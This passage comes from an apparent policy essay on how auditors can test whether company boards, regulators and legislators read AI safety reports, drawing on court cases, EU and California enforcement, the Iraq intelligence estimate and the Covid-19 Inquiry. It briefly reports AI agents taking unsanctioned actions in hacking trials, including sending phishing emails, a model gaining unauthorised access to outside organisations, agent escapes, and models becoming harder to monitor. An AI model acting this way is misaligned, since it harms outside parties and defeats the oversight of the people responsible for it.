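Minutes can also make a board look more rigorous than it was. ASIC noted that Canada's regulator expects financial institutions to show in their minutes that directors challenge management effectively, and that companies now document challenges more rigorously as a result. The rule probably prompts some real challenges, but it also gives the minute-taker a reason to turn a mild query into a "robust discussion". Detail is the best protection against this. A minute that gives a director's question, the answer and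 the change that followed is harder to invent than "The committee discussed the safety report at length", especially if the people named have to approve it.

An auditor can interview directors separately about what a report meant to them. ASIC's interviews turned up problems that minutes would probably have missed. At two companies, some directors couldn't explain the measures attached to the company's stated appetite for compliance risk, or understood them inconsistently. At one company, the chief risk officer doubted the accuracy of a compliance measure and suggested the company was going to abandon it. The chair of the risk committee, interviewed separately, defended the measure and suggested there was no such plan.

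Directors can prepare for an interview, so good answers may show only that they read the report the day before. Six months later, a director who read the report carefully may remember little of it and seem not to have read it. The auditor should therefore hold short interviews soon after the meeting, give little notice of the topic, and ask what the director thought when the board made its decision.

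These checks are too weak to use alone, but together they can be persuasive because a director would have to fake each one in a different way. An auditor could pick two or three findings that matter to the decision from the body of a safety report, then look for them in the advance questions, the minutes and a ten-minute conversation with each director. A director who prepared well enough to pass all three checks would have learned much of what the report was meant to convey.

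### What courts expect of directors

Australian judges have been unusually explicit about how much directors must read. The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). The directors of Centro, a property group, had approved accounts that wrongly classed about $1.5 billion of one entity's short-term liabilities as long-term and omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. The directors argued that management and the auditors had missed the errors too.

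Justice Middleton ruled against the directors. He held that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, but each must "read, understand and focus upon" any report that the law requires directors to approve or adopt. He called these directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody had suggested they were dishonest, but they had missed something that he thought a careful reading would have revealed.

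The directors also complained about the volume of paper. Part of ASIC's case rested on two pages of a 72-page business plan, inside a pack of more than 1,180 pages, and the plan's executive summary left out the information on them. The judge did not decide whether those two pages would have been enough on their own, because the directors had the information from other documents. But he did not accept volume as a general excuse. He reasoned that a board controls what it receives, so it could have prevented an overload, and that if the papers were long the directors may have needed more time.

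But he limited this ruling to financial statements, and said that volume and complexity might excuse a failure to read "less significant documents". It is unclear whether an AI safety report would count as less significant. It may matter far more to the public than a set of accounts, but the strict duty covers documents that the law requires directors to approve, and the EU Code doesn't require a company to give its directors the Model Report.

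A more recent case, closer to AI safety, is the same court's March 2026 ruling on Star Entertainment, a casino company accused of mishandling money-laundering risks. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), it was the first case against a board over its oversight of non-financial risk, and the decision was still open to appeal. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the court found against two executives and cleared the non-executive directors.

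Star's board packs contained warnings, but some were in appendices and the chief executive's reports understated others. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executives could rely on the chief executive and the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, to alert them to serious risks. Neither did, and ASIC could not show that the directors should have discovered the problems themselves, particularly when nothing had given them reason to distrust management.

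Taken together, Justice Lee's remarks on reading most likely mean that directors may read board packs selectively, provided they do it diligently and ask questions when something looks wrong. This would not excuse a director who never opened the pack. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) reports his view that modern packs are almost "oppressive", but that their volume does not excuse a director for being unaware of what they contain. But according to the Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors*, he also observed that no rational person could meaningfully evaluate every page in the time available, so directors inevitably concentrate on what looks important.

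The ruling in favour of Star's board is poor evidence that its members read their papers well. The judge had to decide only whether ASIC had proved the particular breaches it alleged. In a passage quoted by Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), he noted that the evidence did not show directors pressing managers hard on whether the company was acting ethically and lawfully.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts focus on whether the board has a system for learning about serious risks. The main example is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths. A shareholder sued the board, a lower court dismissed the claim and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it.

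JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* reports the court's finding that, before the outbreak, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. According to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received tests showing listeria in some plants, but the minutes recorded "no board-level discussion" of them.

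Blue Bell argued that it already operated under extensive food-safety regulation. The court said that nominal compliance with those rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that filed every report California and the EU require if its directors discussed none of them.

Still, *Marchand* falls far short of requiring directors to read every paper. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored clear warnings. A director who carelessly skipped one safety report would probably not be liable if the board had a reasonable reporting system and used it. The court also decided only that the claim could proceed, without finding the directors liable.

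### What is public about AI developers' boards

Large companies increasingly tell investors who on the board oversees AI. In a study for the accounting firm EY of Fortune 100 companies' disclosures, Niemann found that 48% mentioned AI risk in describing the board's oversight in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. About 40% had made at least one board committee, usually the audit committee, responsible for AI, up from 11% in 2024. Most of these companies use AI but don't develop the most advanced models. The disclosures also cover who is responsible for AI, and a company can give a committee that responsibility without any director reading more about it.

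Anthropic's policy says that its directors should receive every Risk Report and must approve some of them, so in those cases there should be a decision to examine. But the policy can't show whether a director read past the summary. At most of the other companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, an outsider could not even tell whether a report was supposed to reach the board.

A developer could fill much of this gap without disclosing anything dangerous. It could publish the date directors received each safety report, the date of the related decision, whether they received the full text or a summary, and a few of the questions they asked, with sensitive details removed. The doubts about AI tools and rehearsal would still apply to published questions, but outsiders could at least compare the questions with the report.

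Without such disclosure, the evidence may emerge only after something has gone wrong. ASIC used legal powers to obtain the banks' board papers, and the details of Centro's 1,180-page pack came out at trial. *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that the shareholder in the Blue Bell case built the claim on internal company documents, obtained under a Delaware law that lets shareholders demand a company's books and records. Shareholders in an AI developer incorporated in Delaware could try the same, but members of the public without shares could not.

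## Checking whether a regulator has reviewed what it was sent

A board oversees one company, but a regulator may receive reports from many and has to decide which to open first. When an agency says it has "reviewed" a safety report, it could mean any of four things. Staff may only have received it. They may have triaged it, reading only enough to decide how urgent it is and who should handle it. They may have read the findings and the evidence behind them. Or they may have verified it by comparing some of the developer's claims with evidence the developer did not select, such as complete test logs or a repeat of the test.

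The evidence that an agency has received and read a report is much the same as for a board, mainly logs and pointed questions. Triage should produce a written rating, with the reason for it and the name of the official who gave it. Verification should produce results that someone else can compare with the developer's.

An agency doesn't have to do all four for every report. An official can reasonably leave a minor update to a Model Report for later if they write down why. Doing one of the four well also doesn't guarantee the others. For example, Services Australia's staff verified the flaw behind the Medicare breach but gave the incident a low rating, and the minister then treated it as urgent.

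### The AI Office before it could enforce

The AI Office employs over 140 staff, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* takes these figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They predate the office's enforcement powers. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that the office belongs to, and a panel of outside scientists advises the office.

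So if Model Reports go unread, the main reason is probably not a lack of people who can understand them. But it is unclear from the headcount how many of the 40 are assigned to read them, and the unit presumably also meets companies, follows up incidents and prepares guidance.

Developers of the most advanced models had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it against them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

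It would be hard for officials to hold a technical discussion of a company's risk assessment without having read something about it. But the Commission's account of its own diligence doesn't say how many reports it read, how many meetings it held or how many practices changed. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. That makes it likely that the meetings took place, though not that officials had read the reports beforehand.

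Outsiders can't even tell what the office had received about the Hugging Face intrusion. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business site Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post. Publishing the date on the receipt would settle the question without revealing anything about the incident.

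### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler and Wright (2026, *AI Round-Up*) both give that date. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be wrong because Virkkunen had discussed them in an interview published on the 26th.

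That interview, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, is the fullest public account of what the office asked. The Commission sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen would not name them. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. Separately, it sent questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

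To pick the companies for its copyright requests, the office must have kept some record of which ones had published the summary and which had replied. Officials would not have needed to read any summary closely, since a missing document is easy to spot.

The safety requests are harder to interpret. Officials may have read a company's Model Report and found its account of security not detailed enough. They would have had as much reason to ask if the company had sent no report, which is possible because the Code of Practice is voluntary. They might also have asked for something already in a report nobody had opened, or known the answer and wanted it in a form that exposes the company to a fine if it is wrong or misleading.

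The number of requests is not a reliable measure of how much officials read. Virkkunen said that the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. The office may therefore have sent no request to the companies whose documents it knew best. If requests rise next year, the reason could be either that officials are reading more or that companies are telling them less.

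As with directors' questions, the wording would be much better evidence. The office has not published its questions, and Mätzler's account suggests that at least some were standard. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced ones, received extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. The questionnaires could still have included questions written for one company. The recipients could show whether they did by publishing a few of the questions with the sensitive parts removed.

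### What followed in the autumn

The follow-up to the summer's incidents is better evidence that the AI Office reads what it is sent. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an incident in which one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials presumably read at least part of these documents before judging them insufficient. But the documents seem to have been the companies' accounts of the incidents, and nothing suggests that they included Model Reports.

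The timing of the requests is a little uncertain. When Virkkunen spoke in Dublin in October, she may have been describing the August requests, because she listed the same subjects of security, external evaluation and monitoring. But sources quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission approached both firms about the breaches in October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November. In December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies.

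The Commission's later questions were quite specific, judging from the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

That last question may be the best public sign so far that a finding in a developer's safety report reached the AI Office and prompted it to act. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. An official who knew this would have had good reason to ask about it, but could have learned it from the card itself, which is public, from a newspaper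 article, or from the scientific panel. The question is therefore decent evidence that the finding reached the office, but weak evidence about whether anyone there reads what companies send in confidence.

Formal proceedings would produce firmer evidence of whether the Commission has reviewed what it was sent. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open them against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. It will first have to answer the argument that the Act doesn't cover models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

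Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure, in force since 10 August 2026. It covers access to models, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to comment in writing on preliminary findings. If officials dispute particular claims in a Model Report in those findings, they must have read at least those claims, and may have checked them. Even then, the findings would be evidence only about two companies under investigation, and officials might treat an ordinary report from a company with no incidents very differently.

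### How long reading and checking would take

Officials could explain unread reports by saying that they have too few people. A rough calculation makes this hard to accept for reading, though not for verification. Suppose the AI Office received 30 Model Reports a year, each 200 pages long, and its staff read 30 pages an hour. The number of reports is invented, because the office appears to have published no count. The length is close to that of Anthropic's August risk report, and the speed is the one van Gaver assumed for board papers. The reading would then take

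30 × 200 ÷ 30 = 200 hours a year,

or five hours for each of 40 safety staff. Each row of the table below keeps the changes made in the rows above it and adds one more.

| Assumption | Total hours a year | Hours for each reader |
|---|---|---|
| 30 reports of 200 pages, 30 pages an hour, 40 readers | 200 | 5 |
| Staff read only 11 pages an hour | 545 | 14 |
| Two people read every report | 1,091 | 27 |
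| Each company sends a second full version during the year | 2,182 | 55 |
| Only 10 staff are free to read | 2,182 | 218 |

In the last row, ten people each spend about five and a half weeks a year reading, which adds up to less than one and a half full-time jobs in an office of 140. Timing could be a bigger problem than the annual total. If six developers released models in the same fortnight, ten staff reading at the slower speed, with two on every report, would each have about 22 hours of reading in those two weeks, which they could do if they put off other work.

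Verification takes far longer than reading. Suppose each report depends on 20 claims that could change the decision, and an official needs 40 hours to check each claim by asking for the logs, repeating the analysis and questioning the company about any mismatch. Checking every claim in 30 reports would take 24,000 hours, or 15 full weeks for each of the 40 staff. That is 120 times the reading time in the first row.

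The 40 hours is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. At ten hours a claim, the work falls to 6,000 hours in total, which the unit could just about manage in a month if it did little else. At 200 hours a claim, which might be realistic for repeating a demanding evaluation from scratch, each person would need 3,000 hours, or nearly two working years.

Repeating the most dangerous tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran 122 trials of AI agents' hacking ability. Wright recounts that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those trials. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's security team noticed and contained the activity within about an hour. A regulator without such a team should probably not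 run these tests itself, so its cost per claim also includes building a team or paying someone who has one.

The regulator will therefore have to sample. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, two of them badly wrong, and officials check *n* of the 20 at random. If they always recognise a bad claim when they check it, the chance that they miss both is (20 − *n*)(19 − *n*) ÷ 380.

| Claims checked in each report | Hours for 30 reports | Chance of finding at least one of the two bad claims |
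|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,600 | 28% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 45% |
| 10 | 12,000 | 76% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 100% |

Three checks would usually miss both errors. But officials who have read the report should do better than the table suggests, because they can pick the claims the argument most depends on, or those with the thinnest evidence, instead of choosing at random. They will also find some faults without running any tests, as METR did by working through Anthropic's argument about automated research. An agency probably makes better use of its staff by reading every report and checking a few claims than by running a few elaborate tests and leaving most reports unread.

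Some disagreements would remain even if a regulator repeated the test perfectly. Martino Lena gives the example of how OpenAI scored Astra's refusals in a capability test. OpenAI counted them as successes, treating the model as able to do the task but unwilling. A regulator that counted them as failures would get a lower score, and neither side would have made a mistake. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one if the danger is underestimating the model, and the company partly disclosed it. She objects that nothing in the card identifies the choice as a judgement rather than a technical necessity.

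She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements, and require each company to record what it decided at each one. This would help officials compare companies and cost much less than testing. But it would also make reports longer, and companies could fill in the new entries with stock phrases. The proposal would work best if the new entries replaced some of what developers now write.

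Others want the EU to fund more checking. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask for the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. The calculation above supports their view of where the shortage is. It can't be used to estimate how many people the office would need, because that depends on how much work it takes to check each claim, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

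### California

Much less is public about Cal OES, which appears not to have published how many staff handle AI reports or how many reports it has received. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but early that year Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the agency had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering only contact details. The secure portal came later, so anyone counting the first filings would need to search email inboxes as well as the portal's records.

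Someone who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, has since moved to Cal OES. The agency therefore has at least one person who has thought hard about what to do with these reports, though this doesn't show that the person reads them.

Outsiders will find it difficult to learn more. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that incident reports and summaries of internal use are both exempt from public-records requests. The annual reports due from 2027 need not cover how many summaries arrived or what staff did with them.

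SB 53 doesn't provide much for verification either. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI wanted a stronger federal law and had reason to stress SB 53's weaknesses, but its description fits the Hugging Face case, where public debate about whether OpenAI should have reported began with press coverage and a legislative hearing.

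California now plans to have other organisations do much of the checking. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. It also announces recommendations, published in November and not yet law, for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and for wider incident reporting. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES when drafting them, but this doesn't show that Cal OES drew on anything developers had sent it.

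Outside auditors could do the most expensive part of the work for Cal OES. But an auditor's finding that a safeguard failed is useful to the state only if an official reads the audit, so the state would need to record what happened to the audits as carefully as what happened to the developers' own reports.

Wider incident reporting would make triage more important, because Cal OES would receive more reports and a larger share would be minor. Singer and colleagues count triage among the state's early design choices, and they also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A good triage rule would at least have to distinguish how much harm an incident did from how much danger it revealed. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so an official who sorted reports by casualties would have ranked it near the bottom.

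An auditor can test triage with little work, but has to look at the reports that staff set aside. Suppose Cal OES received 100 incident reports in a year and rated ten of them urgent. Checking those ten would reveal any false alarms, but not the urgent reports that staff had missed. If the auditor instead rated a random 20 of the other 90, without seeing the original ratings, and found two urgent ones, the best estimate would be that the 90 included about nine urgent reports. Staff would then have missed nearly half of the year's urgent incidents. A sample of 20 is too small to make that figure reliable, but finding two would be reason enough to read the other 70.

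## Checking whether ministers and legislators read reports

A regulator's staff may have to read a safety report in full, but a minister rarely does. Officials and advisers condense the report into a short submission, often with a recommendation, and the minister decides on the basis of that. This is sensible, since ministers don't have time to read every long report sent to their department. Asking whether the minister read the report will therefore usually produce an uninformative "no". It is more useful to ask which parts of the report were included in the submission the minister read.

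An investigator can start by listing what a decision-maker would need from the original report: its main conclusion, how confident the writers were, the best evidence against it, any expert who disagreed, and what the minister has to decide. The investigator then checks for each item in every later version, up to the one the minister received. In the Medicare case, this check would have shown that OpenAI's admission about program files and settings was in its email but missing from the submission that the minister's office circulated.

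METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report faulted the argument but not the conclusion, so a summary could easily distort it. An official with room for one sentence could accurately write either "Independent experts agree that the risk is low" or "Independent experts found the company's safety argument inadequate", and a minister might well act differently depending on which one they read.

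### What downloads measure

Some large organisations have counted downloads to find out whether anyone reads their reports. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) examined 1,611 policy reports that the Bank published in the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them (32%) from the Bank's main document database, and only 13% had at least 250 downloads. These figures look bad for the Bank, which meant 55% of the reports to inform government policy.

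The download figures are less damning than they first appear. Newer reports had had less time to accumulate downloads, and 41% of those from 2012 had none, compared with 29% of those from 2008. The software could not show where downloads came from, so a download by a finance minister counted the same as one by a student. Doemeland and Trevino also point out that many of the reports dealt with narrow technical questions or the design of particular loans, and so never needed a large audience.

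The World Bank made further objections in *Of report downloads and impact*, a reply to press coverage that took the study to mean most of the Bank's reports went unused. Staff had delivered the reports directly to the governments that commissioned them, and often emailed or printed copies for others. Some reports were in the database only because the Bank's transparency policy required it to publish them. The Bank also had a second online repository, which the study did not count.

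But the Bank went too far in the other direction when it wrote, "We know these reports are read by the clients who commissioned them". Its main evidence was a survey in which clients reported that more than three-quarters of projects had led to a change in policies, regulations or institutions. They answered that question for only 113 of the 210 projects. If 77% of the 113 led to a change, that is about 87 projects, so the true share of all 210 could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the others led to a change, to 88%, if all of them did. This range assumes that the answers were accurate, and the leaders of the teams that wrote the reports could choose who answered. Those leaders judged that only 32% of reports meant to inform government policy had fully met that aim.

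The United Nations has published less detail. *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (Nichols, 2025) covers a briefing in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres told member countries that one in five UN reports had fewer than 1,000 downloads, while the top 5% had over 5,500. He added that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it. It's also unclear whether 1,000 is a low number, since it would be enough for the delegations of all 193 member states to download a report five times each.

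Neither set of figures gives the share of addressees who read the reports. To calculate that, the researchers would have needed a list of the people each report was for and a record of which of them opened it. Download counts can't replace these, because all the downloads could come from other people and ministers may read a report on paper. Download counts for AI system cards would likewise not show whether any legislator had opened one.

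### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

The United States Senate's vote on war with Iraq is much closer to the right kind of test, because one report was addressed to a known group, which then made one decision. In October 2002 the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise the war. Ten days earlier, American intelligence agencies had issued a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. All senators could read it, as could aides with security clearance. At 30 pages an hour, its 92 pages would take about three hours to read.

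The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* gives the fullest count of readers, based on a survey the Washington newspaper carried out more than four years after the vote. Twenty-two senators said they had read the whole document before the vote, 38 said they had not or could not recall, six declined to comment, and 30 did not reply. The 22 were 37% of those who gave an answer and 22% of the Senate.

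Other evidence suggests the true number was lower. In 2004 a newspaper had reported that only six senators read the estimate, citing logs they had to sign. A former senior intelligence staffer told The Hill that certainly fewer than ten had read it. But by then the Senate Intelligence Committee said no record existed of who had read it. A former chief counsel of the committee had written in the Washington Post (2004) that staff used to keep a docket sheet of who entered the secure room. That makes the report about logs more believable, but it doesn't show what the logs for 2002 contained.

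The senators' own accounts probably overstate how many of them read the estimate. By the time of the survey it was clear that the intelligence had been badly wrong, and several senators running for president had to explain why they had not read the estimate. Former senator John Edwards told a campaign audience that he had read it and later took this back. The logs could undercount readers. Senator Russ Feingold saw a draft at a closed hearing, and an aide might have read the estimate and briefed a senator on it. It seems safe to conclude that most senators did not read the full document, and that somewhere between six and 22 did.

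It is much harder to say whether reading the estimate would have changed the result. Patrick Leahy read it and found enough in it to vote against the war, while Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had banned weapons. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* notes that Bob Graham, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, voted against the war and cited the dissents in the document. Feingold was unconvinced after the briefings alone. Senators who already had doubts may also have been more inclined to look for the full text. To defeat the resolution, 28 of its 77 supporters would have had to change their votes, and the accounts of senators who read the estimate don't suggest a shift of that size.

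Most senators relied on summaries and briefings instead. "I read the summary, but I didn't read the full report," John Kerry told The Hill, explaining that senior officials had briefed him in person. This would have been reasonable if the shorter versions had been faithful to the estimate. The committee later compared the classified text with the white paper, an unclassified version the government had released to the public. The table lists some of the differences it found, as described in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* (Los Angeles Times) and *Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper* (Jehl, 2004).

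| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, with "little specific information" | "A few hundred metric tons", with no caveat |
| Production of chemical weapons | Renewed production, introduced by "We assess that" | Renewed production, given as fact |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagreed that Iraq had probably built them for biological attacks | Disagreement left out |
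| Aluminium tubes | State Department analysts saw no conclusive link to a nuclear weapons programme | Disagreement left out |
| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert agents | The same, with the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" added |

Some of these changes had an innocent explanation, which makes them more worrying because the same thing could happen to other reports. Officials told the committee they had removed phrases like "we assess" only for style, because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. An editor following that rule could make estimates read as facts without intending to mislead anyone. Nobody could tell the committee who had added the words about the American homeland.

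The committee's vice-chairman, Jay Rockefeller, thought it highly significant that every change made the threat look greater. In the Medicare case, the submission made the breach look less serious than OpenAI's email had. An investigator therefore can't assume that summaries tend to be either more alarming or more reassuring than the original. In both cases, the shorter version left out the qualification that might have prompted readers to ask a question.

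President Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate. Congressional officials told Jehl that the summary had few of the qualifiers and none of the dissents, but they were relying on Senate staff notes, and the summary was still classified. The full estimate was probably more balanced, because these documents include the view of any contributing agency that disagrees on a major conclusion (National Journal, 2006). Bush and his advisers also had the full estimate, and "we expect people to read beyond one page," a senior intelligence official told Jehl.

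The acting head of the CIA, John McLaughlin, made a similar defence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, he admitted that the estimate's "Key Judgments", the summary at the front, had too few qualifications, but argued that anyone who read the whole document would find plenty to debate. He was probably right, but very few of the people voting had read it all. Putting a caveat where only those who read all 92 pages will see it in practice withholds it from most of the audience.

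### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The Iraq estimate at least contained the doubts that the shorter versions left out. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024) describes a case in which ministers' advice never included much of what they needed. It was the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had legal powers to demand evidence, examined more than 18,000 relevant documents on the country's pandemic preparations and heard 68 witnesses. Hallett concluded that officials and advisers had not given ministers a broad enough range of scientific opinion and policy options, and that ministers had not sufficiently challenged the advice they received.

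Much of the problem lay in the questions the government asked, and a health secretary could have read everything two of its advisory groups wrote and still have prepared for the wrong disease. The expert group on new respiratory viruses mostly worked on tasks the health department set it. One member, Wendy Barclay, said that these tasks filled its agendas and left no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. The chair of the committee on vaccines said that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked it to consider planning for any pandemic except influenza.

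An investigator needs to check the request that led to a report as well as whether the report's contents reached the minister, because the most important gap may be in the request. If a minister asks whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, a thorough and accurate answer may not mention whether the model could evade its developer's control.

The witnesses disagreed about how to fix this. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the respiratory virus group, thought advisory groups should answer the questions put to them and departments should choose those questions more carefully. Christopher Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, suggested that advisers spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on issues it has not raised. Hallett sided with Whitty. Van-Tam's approach makes it clearer who is responsible for what, but it depends on officials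 already knowing which questions matter, and they evidently did not know this before 2020.

Ministers also received reassurance that turned out to be wrong. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 began, said officials had assured him the UK was among the best-placed countries in the world to respond to a pandemic. A 2019 international index had also ranked the UK second in the world for health security. Hallett attributed such errors partly to "groupthink", and many witnesses agreed, though two rejected that explanation.

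Sometimes the words were accurate but easy to pass over. In 2019, briefings to the Cabinet Office minister Oliver Dowden used the word "re-prioritisation" for moving staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. One fairly plain passage from January described officials as having "paused all other activity" apart from a few essential tasks but, as Hallett quotes it, does not name the pandemic work that had stopped. By June 2020 the government had not completed 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Hallett thought the work would have missed its deadline even without the Brexit preparations.

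Cygnus produced one of the clearest examples in the report of a minister engaging with advice. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, which they said would save more lives. He refused, partly because he did not think a minister should make that decision, and officials developed new protocols as a result. The exercise required him to decide, which a report sent "for information" does not. He had no medical expertise, and the same proposal in a written plan might well have passed through his office without comment.

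Hallett wants ministers to say "tell me about the debate" whenever they take advice on preparedness. Hunt recalled that William Hague, his predecessor as foreign secretary, had told officials to inform him of any disagreement among them. An instruction like this is easy to check afterwards by seeing whether each submission describes the disagreement.

An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' reactions to the news, called it unrealistic to expect people without scientific training to ask the right questions. This objection has some merit, since it became obvious only after 2020 that somebody should have asked about coronaviruses. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, gave a reasonable reply in his evidence to the inquiry. He thought it absurd to suppose that he could overrule scientists on their own subject, but believed an outsider could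 still ask whether they had considered the right questions. Whitty also warned that having to choose between rival scientific opinions in the middle of an emergency would not help ministers. Hallett accepted that this might be true, but replied that ministers have time to consider those opinions beforehand.

Some of the scientists had little idea whether the government had acted on their advice. This suggests asking the people who wrote a report what they heard back, an easy check that needs no access to a minister's papers. Hearing nothing doesn't prove that nobody read the report, but a writer who received follow-up questions from the minister's office can produce them as dated evidence.

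### Evidence for AI reports

The hearings in California and Australia on the AI incidents of 2026 are good evidence that legislators were interested, but only weak evidence that they had read safety reports. A legislator can ask about a break-in after reading a newspaper article.

A question, letter or committee report would be better evidence if it used something found only in the body of a long document. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, suits this check because it has shorter versions for policymakers. An investigator could list a dozen findings and caveats that appear in the full text but not the summaries, then search hearing transcripts and committee reports for them. If a committee repeats one of these caveats, somebody there probably read that part of the full text, whereas a committee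 that cites only the title may not have read any of it.

When a minister or legislator mentions a caveat from a report, an aide or an AI tool may have found it, as with directors' questions. A minister may also read a report privately and never mention it, so a search that finds no mentions can't show that nobody read it.

The best evidence is the submission itself. Outsiders can see it in the Medicare case only because the minister released it. Other governments could publish their submissions on AI safety reports after a delay, with sensitive details removed. Readers could then check whether the submissions still included the developer's stated confidence, its main caveats and any expert disagreement.

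## Testing whether readers have understood

A submission can include every caveat from the original report and still leave a minister with the wrong idea of the risk. It may use vague words for probability or unfamiliar measures. It may leave out how the developer ran the tests, and the minister may take a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Nobody appears to have measured how often readers misunderstand AI safety reports, but there are good experiments on how people interpret probability words and how officials respond to large and small effects.

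### Words for probability

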